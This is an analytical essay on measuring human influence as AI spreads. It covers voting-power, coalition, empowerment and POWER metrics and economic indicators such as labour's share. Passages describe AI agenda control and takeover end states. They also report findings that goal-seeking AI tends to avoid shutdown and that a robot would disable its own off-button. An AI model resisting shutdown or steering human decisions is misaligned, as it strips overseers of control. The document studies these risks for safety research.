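A loss of influence is measured against some earlier or alternative state of affairs. British women got the vote on the same terms as men in 1928, so comparing today with 1910 would show a large gain in the typical person's influence over the state. British trade union membership peaked in 1979 and has roughly halved since, so comparing today with 1979 would show a loss of influence at work. Someone who uses 1979 as the reference may regard strong unions as normal, while an employer may regard that year as an aberration.

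The hypothesis attributes the loss of human influence to AI, so the relevant comparison is with what would have happened had AI not replaced human work and judgement. This comparison doesn't require deciding whether a past year, such as 1979, was good, but it is hard to make because nobody can observe the alternative. Researchers can compare places or industries that adopt AI at different times, though late adopters may differ in other ways too.

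The choice is harder still because schools, churches, newspapers and advertisers were shaping what people wanted long before chatbots did, so there is no past year in which preferences were free of influence. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this difficulty by randomly assigning some people to a control group. Their experiments measure how much a conversation changed opinions that other influences had already formed. Once almost everybody talks to AI systems regularly, it will be difficult to find a comparable control group for a whole society.

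### How far the replies go

One reply to the weighting problem is to let people set the weights themselves. Researchers could ask the city's residents how much each decision matters to them, and would not have to agree with the answers. The residents would presumably put policing well above benches. If residents disagree among themselves, researchers can adapt a method that Foster describes for a person unsure of her own preferences. Under this method, one set of options offers at least as much freedom as another only if its best option is at least as good according to every preference she might have. This leaves many pairs of sets unranked.

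This reply fails when somebody has shaped the rankings. An AI system that convinced residents that benches matter more than policing would raise their measured influence without giving them a say in anything new. Researchers could keep using the weights from an earlier survey, but they would need to choose which year's survey to use, and the weights would not reflect how residents had since changed their minds on their own.

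Researchers can also report the result under several sets of weights. Suppose that, on Dahl's measure, residents' power over policing falls from 0.6 to 0.2, while their power over parks rises from 0.3 to 0.8. If policing has weight *w* and parks have weight 1 − *w*, their overall influence goes from 0.3 + 0.3*w* to 0.8 − 0.6*w*. It falls if *w* is greater than 5/9 and rises if *w* is smaller. The two residents may still disagree, but only about whether policing deserves more than about 56 per cent of the weight. If power over parks had also fallen, they would have no reason to disagree, because overall influence would have fallen under any positive weights.

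The best reply to disagreements about weights is to report results under a range of weightings. The same approach works for reference periods, since researchers can publish the whole series and let readers choose the starting year. It also suits the hypothesis, because gradual disempowerment is supposed to affect the economy, the state and culture together. If it happened on the scale that proponents of the hypothesis fear, most reasonable weightings should eventually show a decline in human influence. The results would differ mainly in the early stages, when a warning would be most useful.

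Carter's distinction answers the broader complaint that choosing to measure influence instead of happiness or wealth is already a value judgement. That choice is a value judgement, and whether influence is worth having is a separate question, but once people have decided to measure it, a socialist and a libertarian can take the same measurement and get the same number. The distinction does not settle which weights to use. It is also of limited help when people's wants have been shaped, because the two may agree that a conversation moved opinion by 12.9 points and still disagree about whether it was education or manipulation.

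The agency score in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) leaves most of these choices open. Its scale runs from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong and effective human influence), but the paper states that it is not calibrated, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 would not mean people had lost half their influence. The score also does not settle how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. The AI-run dictatorship might score near 1 or near 0, depending on whose influence the assessors counted.

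The paper says that anyone using the score in practice would have to specify these details. They could do so openly and publish the results under several specifications. The paper also concedes that deciding whether a loss of agency is extensive enough to count as an existential catastrophe is partly a normative judgement. Using different weightings cannot remove that judgement, because deciding how much lost influence amounts to a catastrophe means deciding how much influence is worth.

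## Formal measures of influence

Users of an uncalibrated agency score must decide for themselves what each number means. Other measures have exact definitions, so two people who agree on the facts and the settings will get the same figure. Some are based on which people can settle a decision under an institution's rules. The rest calculate how much a person's actions change later events, whether or not anybody votes.

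### The Banzhaf measure

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf published an attack on weighted voting in local government. One of his examples was the board of Nassau County, New York, where six supervisors had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest could pass a motion together, but one of them could not pass it with only the support of the three smallest. So the supervisor with 21 votes had 18 per cent of the total but could never change a result.

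In Banzhaf's measure, a member is pivotal if changing her vote alone would change the result. Her score is the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which she is pivotal.

On a board of seven people that decides by majority, four votes pass a motion, so a member is pivotal when exactly three of the other six vote yes. Those six can vote in 64 ways, and in 20 of them exactly three vote yes, so each member scores 20/64, or 0.3125. This is Dahl's measure with the added assumption that every other member tosses a coin. The motion passes in 42 of the 64 cases if she votes yes and in 22 if she votes no, a difference of 20/64. Real directors don't vote at random, but the assumption gives every pattern of support and opposition equal weight, so a member's score doesn't change when her colleagues change their minds.

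If three of the seats go to one AI system that casts all three votes the same way, each of the four remaining people faces three other people and the AI, who can vote in 16 ways. She is pivotal in only two of these, when the other three people all vote the opposite way to the AI, so her score falls to 2/16, or 0.125. The AI is pivotal unless all four people agree, so it scores 14/16, or 0.875. Each person has lost 60 per cent of her power, although people still hold 57 per cent of the seats.

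The loss occurs because the three AI systems always vote the same way. Three people who did so would have the same effect, whereas each person's score would remain 0.3125 if the AI systems voted independently. Anyone measuring influence on a real board would therefore have to check whether AI directors from the same supplier tend to agree, even if each officially has its own seat.

If the four people formed a bloc, settling their differences privately and then always voting together, they would win every time, and the AI's score would drop from 0.875 to zero. The 0.875 figure assumes that the people don't coordinate. Since the board's rules are the same in both cases, the rules alone aren't enough to determine how much influence the AI has.

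### Decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to AI's effect on collective decisions in general. Moon and Boudreaux, who work at the American research organisation RAND, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. They model decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member.

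They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. All three change for the board when the AI takes its seats.

| | Seven people | Four people and an AI with three seats |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive coalitions | 64 | 16 |
| Decisive coalitions made up only of people | 64 | 1 |
| Minimal coalitions | 35, each of four people | Four of the AI and one person, one of four people |

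The AI belongs to 15 of the 16 decisive coalitions, and each person belongs to nine. The AI can win with the support of any one person, while the people can win without the AI only if all four agree.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI reduces human agency. The first is *human disenfranchisement*, in which fewer people have decision-making roles. If automation shrank the board from seven people to three, a minimal coalition would need two people instead of four. Each remaining member's Banzhaf score would rise from 0.3125 to 0.5, so a survey of current members would show a gain in influence. Researchers would also have to count the four people who left, whose scores would be zero.

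In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems join the groups that make decisions, as when the AI took three seats. The remaining way is *agenda control*, in which AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide.

An AI system that controls the agenda can have a great deal of influence without having a vote. Suppose people again hold all seven seats on the board, and an AI system picks which two of three serious plans, A, B and C, they vote on. Three members prefer A to B and B to C, two prefer B to C and C to A, and two prefer C to A and A to B. A therefore beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The system can get any of the plans adopted by choosing the pair. For C, it offers A and C. Yet in the vote itself, each member still scores 0.3125, and all 35 minimal coalitions still consist of people.

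In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded.

Researchers can still detect agenda control with the coalition metrics if they apply them to the whole procedure, including the choice of what to vote on. Suppose a proposal passes only if the AI system puts it on the agenda and at least four members then vote for it. Every minimal coalition then consists of four people and the AI. The AI is pivotal whenever at least four members support a proposal, so its Banzhaf score is 64/128, or 0.5. Each person's score is 20/128, or about 0.16, half what it was. If any member could add a proposal that the system had left out, the AI's score would be zero, but a member can use that right only if she knows the proposal exists.

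Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. Such a requirement could be weak. The mixed board would satisfy a rule that every decisive coalition include at least one person, because the AI's three votes are not a majority, but the AI still has seven times the Banzhaf score of any other member.

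### Whether the end state is human disempowerment

The model's end state is "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". In the interview, Boudreaux says that AI systems would be in control at this point, and gives three reasons why people might be unable to regain control. The AI systems would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many decision-making structures would be costly and complex.

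But the condition does not mention AI. The single coalition could be an AI system, a human dictator or four directors who had shut out the other three. It could also be all seven directors, if each of them had a veto.

People could also lose all their influence without this end state occurring. If three independent AI systems ran the board by majority vote, any two could settle a decision. There would then be three minimal coalitions instead of one, and no person would have any say. The end state is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for human disempowerment. It describes how concentrated power is, and researchers need the metric for composition to tell whether people or AI systems hold that power.

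The argument that the end state would last is stronger. A coalition that can settle every choice can also settle who makes future decisions, so nobody outside it could vote it out. The same would be true of a human dictator. A list of coalitions can't show whether skills have been lost or what removing AI would cost, and Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to assess separately whether they could restore human decision-making.

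### Empowerment

Many of the effects people have on the world don't go through a vote. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure for these cases, which they called *empowerment*. They treated an agent's actions as a message and the later state of the world as what comes out at the other end of the line. Empowerment is the most information that the line could carry. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, adds that the measure counts only effects that the agent can perceive. In symbols:

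E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here *s* is the present situation, *A* is the action and *S′* is the later state. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning the later state would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the action. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely. The maximum is over every way the person could distribute their choices among the available actions, so empowerment depends on what they could do rather than what they usually do. Someone whose actions make no difference to the later state has zero bits of empowerment. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of four results has log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

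Suppose a tenant can choose between four heating settings for her flat, but an AI energy manager overrides her with probability *q*, whatever she chose, and sets a fifth temperature instead. If she is equally likely to choose each setting, an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about her choice. The observer can tell which setting she chose if the manager doesn't override her, but learns nothing about her choice if it does, so the resulting temperature carries 2(1 − *q*) bits on average. No other distribution of choices gives a higher average, so this is her empowerment. If the manager overrides her half the time, she has 1 bit, as much as if she had two settings that always worked.

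The empowerment result depends on the overrides being visible. Suppose instead that the manager gives no notice and, when it overrides her, picks one of her four settings at random. If *q* is one half, she gets the setting she chose 62.5 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent with visible overrides, because the manager sometimes picks it by chance. But her empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.45, because the temperature no longer shows whether the manager has overridden her. On Dahl's measure, her power over each setting is 0.5 in both cases.

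Empowerment does not depend on what the person wants. This makes it attractive as a descriptive measure, but it also means that trivial effects count as much as important ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three moves. Under one robot policy, the person can flip seven switches that are irrelevant to the goals, and the robot blocks everything that is relevant. The person can flip one switch or do nothing at each move, so three moves produce 8³, or 512, possible histories, which is an empowerment of 9 bits. Under the other policy, the switches don't work and the person can attain any of the four goals, but there are only 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits.

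Empowerment is thus higher under the policy that leaves the person unable to achieve anything they might want, and the gap grows without limit as the robot adds switches or moves. Measuring in bits does not solve the problem of the forty park benches.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, bring goals into the definition. They wanted to know whether AI systems would tend to gather power whatever their aims, and proved that in many environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open and avoid being shut down. Their definition works for any agent that chooses between actions, so researchers can also use it for people. They write it as POWER, in capitals:

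POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V_R(s) − R(s)]

*R* is a reward function, which assigns each state of the world a number for how much some possible agent would value it. V_R(s) is the highest total reward that an agent with those values could expect, starting from state *s*. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. *E* is the average over many possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front converts a total over all later times into an average per step. POWER is therefore the value an agent could achieve on average across the many goals it might have.

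Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average value of such a number. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in forever has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With four states to choose from, its POWER is 4/5.

An agent with no choices still scores 1/2, because it will like some of what happens to it. In Barry's terms, this part of the score is luck. Suppose somebody overrides the agent with four homes a fraction *q* of the time and sends it permanently to a fifth home. Its POWER is then 0.8 − 0.3*q*. When *q* is one half, the score is 0.65, and only 0.15 of that comes from having a choice. Anyone using POWER to track human influence would do well to subtract the score people would get if they had no choice.

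The result also depends on which reward functions are averaged and how each is weighted. Turner and colleagues point out that some weightings give the highest POWER to a dead end, so they compare situations under many weightings. Suppose one situation offers copies of all the options in another, plus some extra ones. Then, for any starting weighting, the first situation has at least as much POWER as the second under at least half of the versions produced by swapping the rewards between states. This resembles reporting influence under a range of weights, though two real institutions will rarely be so similar that one contains a copy of the other.

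### Adding up the power of many people

POWER and empowerment both describe a single agent. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure for whole populations, which they want AI systems to pursue as an objective. They begin with one person and a list of possible goals. For each goal, they estimate the probability that the person would attain it if they were pursuing it. They then square these probabilities, add them up and take the logarithm:

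W = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + … )

The sum inside the brackets is roughly the number of goals the person can attain. Someone who can reliably attain any one of four goals has 2 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably, so a person who is certain to attain whichever of two goals they choose has 1 bit, while a person with a 50% chance of attaining each of four goals has zero.

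The probabilities depend on how people behave, including their mistakes. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. With 19 options, they choose correctly about 53 per cent of the time, and the sum is 5.3. With 100 options, they choose correctly 17 per cent of the time, and the sum falls to 2.8. On this measure an extra option can reduce someone's power, whereas under Pattanaik and Xu's assumptions it always adds freedom.

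To combine people's sums, Heitzig and Potham divide one by each sum, add the results and make the total negative. A further adjustment discourages large swings in power over time. For two people who each have two reliable goals, the total is −(1/2 + 1/2), or −1. If one of them loses an option, it becomes −(1 + 1/*X*), where *X* is the other person's sum. This is below −1 however large *X* is, so no increase in one person's power can make up for another losing their last real choice. In the AI-run dictatorship, the dictator's vast power would add nothing to the total, and the score would reflect how little everybody else could do.

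Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar formula from explicit assumptions. One requires that transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one improves the score. Another requires that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. They describe the settings in their formulas as normative and accept that some of their assumptions may seem extreme. A socialist and a libertarian could perhaps agree on how many goals one person can attain, but they would still disagree about how much equality should count when combining individual scores into a single number.

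Comparing the totals across years also requires care. If the population doubles and everyone keeps the same power, the sum doubles and the score gets worse. Averaging over people would avoid this. Heitzig and Potham expect very large settings to raise questions about population ethics and who counts as human.

Another problem is that people's power can depend on AI. If a tenant can attain twenty goals because an AI assistant helps her, all twenty count towards her power, even if the assistant could stop helping tomorrow. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a robot pursuing their measure would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. To correct this, they suggest making the robot assume a small probability that it will start acting at random or even reducing human power. Someone measuring influence could make a similar correction by estimating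 how much of a person's power would remain if the assistant stopped working.

### The remote control with unlabelled buttons

Suppose a remote control has four unlabeled buttons, and each button always produces the same result, different from the others'. A person who has never used it has a large influence on what happens but can't choose a particular result, because they don't know which button produces it. Their empowerment is 2 bits, the same as if every button were clearly labeled.

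The official who approves AI recommendations without reading them is in much the same position. If he can accept or reject each of 400 files, he has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible combinations of decisions, or 400 bits of empowerment.

POWER has the same fault, because it assumes that the agent always acts optimally. Turner and colleagues recognise this with the example of a lottery. Some sequence of actions leads a person to buy the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore replace the best possible plan with the best plan the agent knows about. One of their examples has five final outcomes and an enormous number of actions. Two of the outcomes can each be reached by only one action, while the other three are easy to reach. If each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing scores 1/2, one that can find the three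 easy outcomes scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6.

People can be wrong about what they can do, so asking them isn't enough. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of an agent's actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. The person with the unlabelled remote thinks any button could do anything, so their subjective empowerment is zero bits, which seems right. If every button is given a wrong label and the person trusts the labels, they believe they can choose any of the four results. Their subjective empowerment is then 2 bits, even though they never get the result they aim for.

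Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They consider an observer who tries to infer a person's goal from what happens. If someone rewires the interface so that each goal leads to the result of a different one, the observer learns exactly as much as before. In their example with two goals, the results carry 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal under either wiring, but the person succeeds 90 per cent of the time with the correct wiring and never with the wrong one.

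The knowledge condition that would repair these measures therefore has two parts. The person's choices should follow from what they actually know, and the results should follow from how the world actually works. A person controls an outcome to the extent that they would bring it about if they aimed for it under those conditions. Heitzig and Potham's measure already meets this condition if its model of human behaviour is accurate. The different measures give the following results for the remote:

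| | Correct labels | No labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the result one wants | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Subjective empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| POWER | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| POWER, using the plan the person would follow | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Heitzig and Potham's individual power (2025) | 2 bits | −2 bits | Minus infinity |

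The condition also has to specify how much time people get to learn. Someone can discover what four unlabelled buttons do by pressing them, as long as the results are reversible, but the official has no time to read all his files. A sensible version would count what people can find out with the time and help they have. An AI system can make learning easier. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, a robot that tries to increase people's power generally labels its buttons if people are rational enough to use the labels, because they can then get what they want without the robot having to guess it.

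### What data the measures would need

Suppose a city wants to measure influence over its housing office. An AI system ranks the applicants, officials approve the allocations, and a committee sets the policy.

The Banzhaf measure is the easiest to calculate for the committee. Researchers would need its membership, its voting rules and enough voting records to see which members vote as a bloc. The RAND metrics also require researchers to find out who can put a proposal to the committee and who can stop one from reaching it. If an AI system prepares the agenda, the office would have to keep the proposals the system leaves out as well as those it passes on. Rules can also be misleading, as they would have been in Belgium in 1990, when a law appeared to need the king's signature. Researchers would need to find cases where somebody used a formal right and check whether it worked.

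To calculate empowerment, researchers would need the probability of every result after every action, including actions nobody has taken. The office's logs would be a poor source because an official who approves everything leaves no record of what a rejection would do. The city could instead create fictitious applicants, tell officials to reject a random sample of them, and see whether the rejections stood. Researchers would also have to decide how far ahead to look. The calculation may also be a problem, since *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes empowerment as "notoriously expensive to compute" and says researchers often have to approximate it.

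POWER requires the same information about actions and results, plus a weighting of possible goals. A survey of tenants could supply the weights, unless the AI system had shaped what tenants wanted. Researchers could include the knowledge condition by asking officials to predict each decision's results and comparing the predictions with what happened.

Heitzig and Potham's measure requires a list of the goals tenants might have and a model of how tenants would behave when pursuing each one. Their 2025 paper tests the method in a simulated grid with one robot and one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way without knowing where the person wanted to go. A housing office involves far more people and goals, and nobody has as complete a model of it as of that grid.

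Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a method that requires less. The office would record what each tenant wanted before they applied, then calculate how often tenants got what they wanted and how often they would have got it by chance. The chance rate is the share of all the goals on the list that an average result satisfies. A formula uses these two rates to give a minimum, in bits, for how much the results depend on what tenants want.

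For example, suppose tenants get what they want 60 per cent of the time. If an average result satisfies half the goals on the list, chance alone would account for 50 per cent, and the minimum is only about 0.03 bits. If an average result satisfies one goal in ten, the minimum is about 1.08 bits. The same level of satisfaction can therefore correspond to very different amounts of demonstrated influence. The formula also gives a positive figure when tenants do worse than chance, so researchers have to check which of the two rates is higher. And because tenants can only name goals they have thought of, the list would omit any option that the AI system had kept from all of them.

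## Indicators of human control over resources

Formal measures of influence need data that few institutions keep, but governments have published economic statistics for decades. Anyone tracking gradual disempowerment in the economy can therefore start with indicators, which are observable signs of human influence such as labour's share of income. These indicators don't measure influence directly, and most also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

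### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the percentage of the value of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. It indicates how much the economy depends on human work and how much spending power people get from working. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) publishes it every quarter for the nonfarm business sector.

US workers' share of national income was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). It peaked at 66.2 per cent in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) and has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. In early 2000 it was 63.9 per cent (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Most of the fall therefore came long before firms could replace workers with chatbots. Daily Sabah's *US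 workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the movement of manufacturing jobs abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause.

A record low in a single quarter means little, because the Bureau revises its figures. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* reported 54.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, which the Bureau later revised to 53.7. The second quarter's figure was first 52.9 per cent, then 52.8 in the Bureau's *Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026). It must have been revised upward since, because the lowest figure on record is now 53.0. These revisions are about as large as a typical change from one quarter to the next.

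Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share as stable at around 60 per cent for over a century. That figure comes from a different dataset, which the universities of Groningen and California, Davis, compile for whole economies. The Bureau's series covers only about three quarters of the US economy, although news reports often call it a share of GDP. It leaves out government and the rent that GDP treats homeowners as paying themselves. Including government raises labour's share, because the national accounts value government services largely by what they cost to provide, which is mostly pay. Including homeowners' rent lowers the share, because that rent takes hardly any work to produce.

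The series also differ in how they treat self-employed people. A plumber who owns his van and tools earns a single income, and statisticians have to decide how much of it is pay for his work and how much is a return on his equipment. The Bureau assumes that his work earns the same hourly pay as an employee's. Other series use other rules, and some count only employees.

Series also differ in whether they subtract depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it wears out. Suppose a firm adds 100 in value, pays 60 in wages and needs 10 to replace worn-out machines. Labour gets 60 per cent of the total, or two thirds of the 90 left after replacing the machines. If the firm switches to computers that cost 20 a year to replace and pays 53.3 in wages, labour's share of the total falls to 53.3 per cent, but its share of the remaining 80 is still two thirds. Because AI hardware goes out of date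 quickly, a data-centre boom could lower the Bureau's figure even if workers and owners divided the income left after depreciation as before.

None of these series separates typical workers from highly paid ones. A chief executive's bonus counts as compensation, so labour's share could hold steady while most people's pay fell behind.

### When output triples and labour's share halves

Labour's share can fall a long way while workers get richer. Suppose output triples and labour's share falls from 60 to 30 per cent, with the number of workers unchanged. Suppose also that everybody spends a tenth of their income on land, which is fixed in supply.

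| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 30% |
| Wages | 60 | 90 |
| All other income | 40 | 210 |
| Share of the land that wages can buy | 60% | 30% |

Wages rise by half, and would fall only if labour's share dropped below 20 per cent. But the price of land triples, because total spending on it rises from 10 to 30 while the supply stays the same. Workers spend 9 on land instead of 6 but get half as much.

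David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, described a similar sequence in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He expects a long period in which goods and services get cheaper and people live well. The danger comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land, power or some other basic resource becomes scarce. Relative disempowerment can then become absolute even if wages never fall.

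A much milder version of the pattern already appears in the American figures. The Tribune reports that in the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent and inflation-adjusted hourly pay by 1.0 per cent. The average worker was therefore slightly better off while labour's share reached its record low.

Whether workers have lost influence in the worked example depends on how influence is defined. If it means preference satisfaction, they have probably gained, unless they wanted land. If it means power, and power depends on resources relative to what others have, as Dowding argues, they have lost a great deal, because other incomes have grown more than fivefold. The figures don't measure participation, so as many people may be working as before.

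Labour's share does not measure workers' leverage, which depends on what would happen if they stopped working. If the AI systems can't run without human technicians, a strike could halt all 300 units of output, though wages are only 90. If machines could also do the technicians' jobs, a strike would cost the owners little. Workers control more spending than before, but a smaller share of the total. Whether humanity as a whole has lost influence depends on who receives the other 210 units and whether they can decide how to use them.

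### A separate share for AI

National accounts divide income between workers, the owners of capital and the government. They have no separate category for AI systems, so the income these systems generate is recorded as somebody's profit. A separate AI share of GDP would show how much of production depends on AI rather than on people or ordinary machines. No statistical office publishes this share as a standard series, and it isn't obvious how to calculate it.

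Suppose a publisher replaces translators who cost $1 million a year with an AI service that costs $20,000. AI's contribution is $20,000 if measured by what the publisher pays, or $1 million if measured by what the same work used to cost. The first method could give AI a tiny share of GDP even if it did most of the work, because competition had made it cheap. The second would overstate AI's importance if the publisher now translates books it would never have paid a person to translate.

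Data on AI spending are easier to find, but they don't measure human control over resources. According to HeadTopics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* (2026), a Japanese news report on the revised American accounts, business investment grew at an annual rate of 21.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and AI-related spending was the main reason for the upward revision of GDP growth. Firms could be buying systems that make their employees more productive or systems that replace them. Investors' enthusiasm can also raise or lower spending before the systems have produced anything.

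### Household consumption

The share of GDP that goes to personal consumption is a sign of how far the economy produces things for people. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis put this share at about 68 per cent in 2025, close to the 70 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues give. It would fall if AI operations came to buy most of what the economy makes.

The share would also fall during an ordinary investment boom, in a war, or if households decided to save more. The consumption total includes some spending that households don't direct, such as what Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, pays to hospitals. It also doesn't show how spending is distributed among households. According to HeadTopics, high-income households are leading the growth in American consumption, so the share could stay at 68 per cent while most families accounted for less and less of the total.

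### Spending without human approval

Labour's share and consumption's share both measure where money goes. Another possible indicator is the proportion of spending that AI systems carry out without a person approving it, which would measure who makes spending decisions. There is no official data series for this proportion, though a firm could calculate its own from its purchasing records.

Suppose a company lets an AI system place any order below $10,000 without approval. In a year the system places 9,000 orders worth $18 million in total, and managers approve 20 larger ones worth $12 million. The share of purchases that no manager approved is 60 per cent by value and 99.8 per cent by number of orders. If the company raises the limit to $1 million, the share by value could rise to 100 per cent even though the company buys the same things.

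People can control spending without approving each payment. Direct debits and automatic reordering worked this way long before AI systems could write purchase orders, and the account holder could cancel them. A manager who approves every order without reading it reduces the unapproved share to zero without controlling anything. The indicator would be more useful alongside a record of how often people cancelled or changed orders and whether those changes took effect.

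### Ownership of capital

If wages shrink, people's control over resources will depend more on what they own. The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts estimate ownership by combining a household survey with national balance sheets. By these estimates, the richest 1 per cent of American households owned about half of the shares and mutual funds that households held directly in 2025, and the poorer half owned about 1 per cent.

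These figures move with the stock market, since the rich own most of the shares. They also leave out shares that pension funds hold on workers' behalf, which makes ownership look more concentrated than it is. But a worker with a pension usually can't decide what the fund invests in. Claassen argues in *Property and Political Power* (2021) that only "discretionary property", which owners can invest as they choose, gives them political power. By that standard, a family with a house and a pension may get almost no political power from their wealth, even if it is considerable.

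Ownership statistics have a more serious limitation for testing gradual disempowerment. Because AI systems can't legally own anything, people own all private capital, directly or through institutions. The figures can therefore show capital shifting from one group of people to another, but they would not change if AI systems made every decision about how to use it.

### Public revenue from taxing work

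The share of public revenue that comes from taxing work is a sign of how far the state depends on its citizens' labour. In the fiscal year to September 2025, the US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion, of which about 33 per cent came from payroll taxes, 51 per cent from individual income tax and 9 per cent from corporation tax.

Payroll taxes fall on work, but income tax also covers dividends, capital gains and business profits. Wages make up roughly two thirds of the income Americans report to the tax authorities. If wages also account for about two thirds of income tax revenue, taxes on work supply around 67 per cent of federal revenue. This estimate is rough because tax rates differ by type and level of income.

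The share of tax revenue that comes from work also changes when governments change tax law. Federal tariff revenue more than doubled in fiscal 2025, which reduced the share from work even though Americans were working as much as before. The tax system may also encourage automation, since employers pay social security contributions for people and, as Kulveit and colleagues observe, face few equivalent costs for AI systems. Historical evidence is needed to judge whether states that need fewer taxpayers also become less responsive to them.

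### Whether owners would stay in charge

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a falling labour share does not necessarily mean people are losing economic power, because the income would still go to human owners. Even if AI systems earn wages, companies can quickly build more computers, so competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving them nothing to save. If they earn more, governments can tax their income at over 50 per cent and give the proceeds to people.

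He also sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to own capital, since a human owner can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible and then never check on it. He claims only that people would keep economic power, not that many of them would share it.

Jan Kulveit, first author of the 2025 paper, replied that these protections make the state more important. Property is secure only while the state enforces the owner's rights, and taxes help people only if the state passes the money on. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. Another participant pointed out, in Kulveit's defense, that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems a good answer, because even if the state is no more likely to fail people than it is today, people without wages have more to lose if it does.

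Davidson suggests giving everyone a sum of money from taxes on AI and requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns. Citizens would then not need a new grant every year, but they would still need a state that protected their investments.

Kulveit also argued that money can be collected in somebody's name without that person having much say over it. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Its medieval predecessors collected customs that the king helped to set and could spend, and the king now does neither. A critic replied that English kings lost these powers through rebellion and the threat of it, and that Charles I was executed. The history is therefore a poor model of people losing power without noticing, but it still shows that an owner in name may have no control over the money.

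### The example of the aristocracy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the fullest case against relying on ownership, in *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. He gives the example of landed aristocrats in England and elsewhere, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. They were well placed to fund the new factories and railways, yet within one or two centuries they had become minor figures.

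Millidge thinks aristocrats lost out partly because capital shifted from land, which had been the safe investment for centuries, to factories, which grew much faster. Aristocrats could in theory have kept their share by investing in everything, but most of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could not easily identify or buy into. Many industrialists began with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they needed little of the aristocrats' money. Landowners also couldn't charge rents that captured all the gains, because they didn't know how much a factory would earn on a particular site.

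Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that, after a rapid technological transition, everybody will have about equally good AI advice and will earn about the same rate of return. Each owner's share of total wealth would then stay the same, so a household that starts with nothing would still have nothing.

Millidge's central point is that owners' share of value shrinks exponentially if they lose even a small fraction of it to newcomers in each economic generation. If they lose 1 per cent each time, their share after *n* generations is 0.99ⁿ of the original, so it halves in 69 generations. If they lose half each time, which he considers closer to past experience, they have an eighth left after three.

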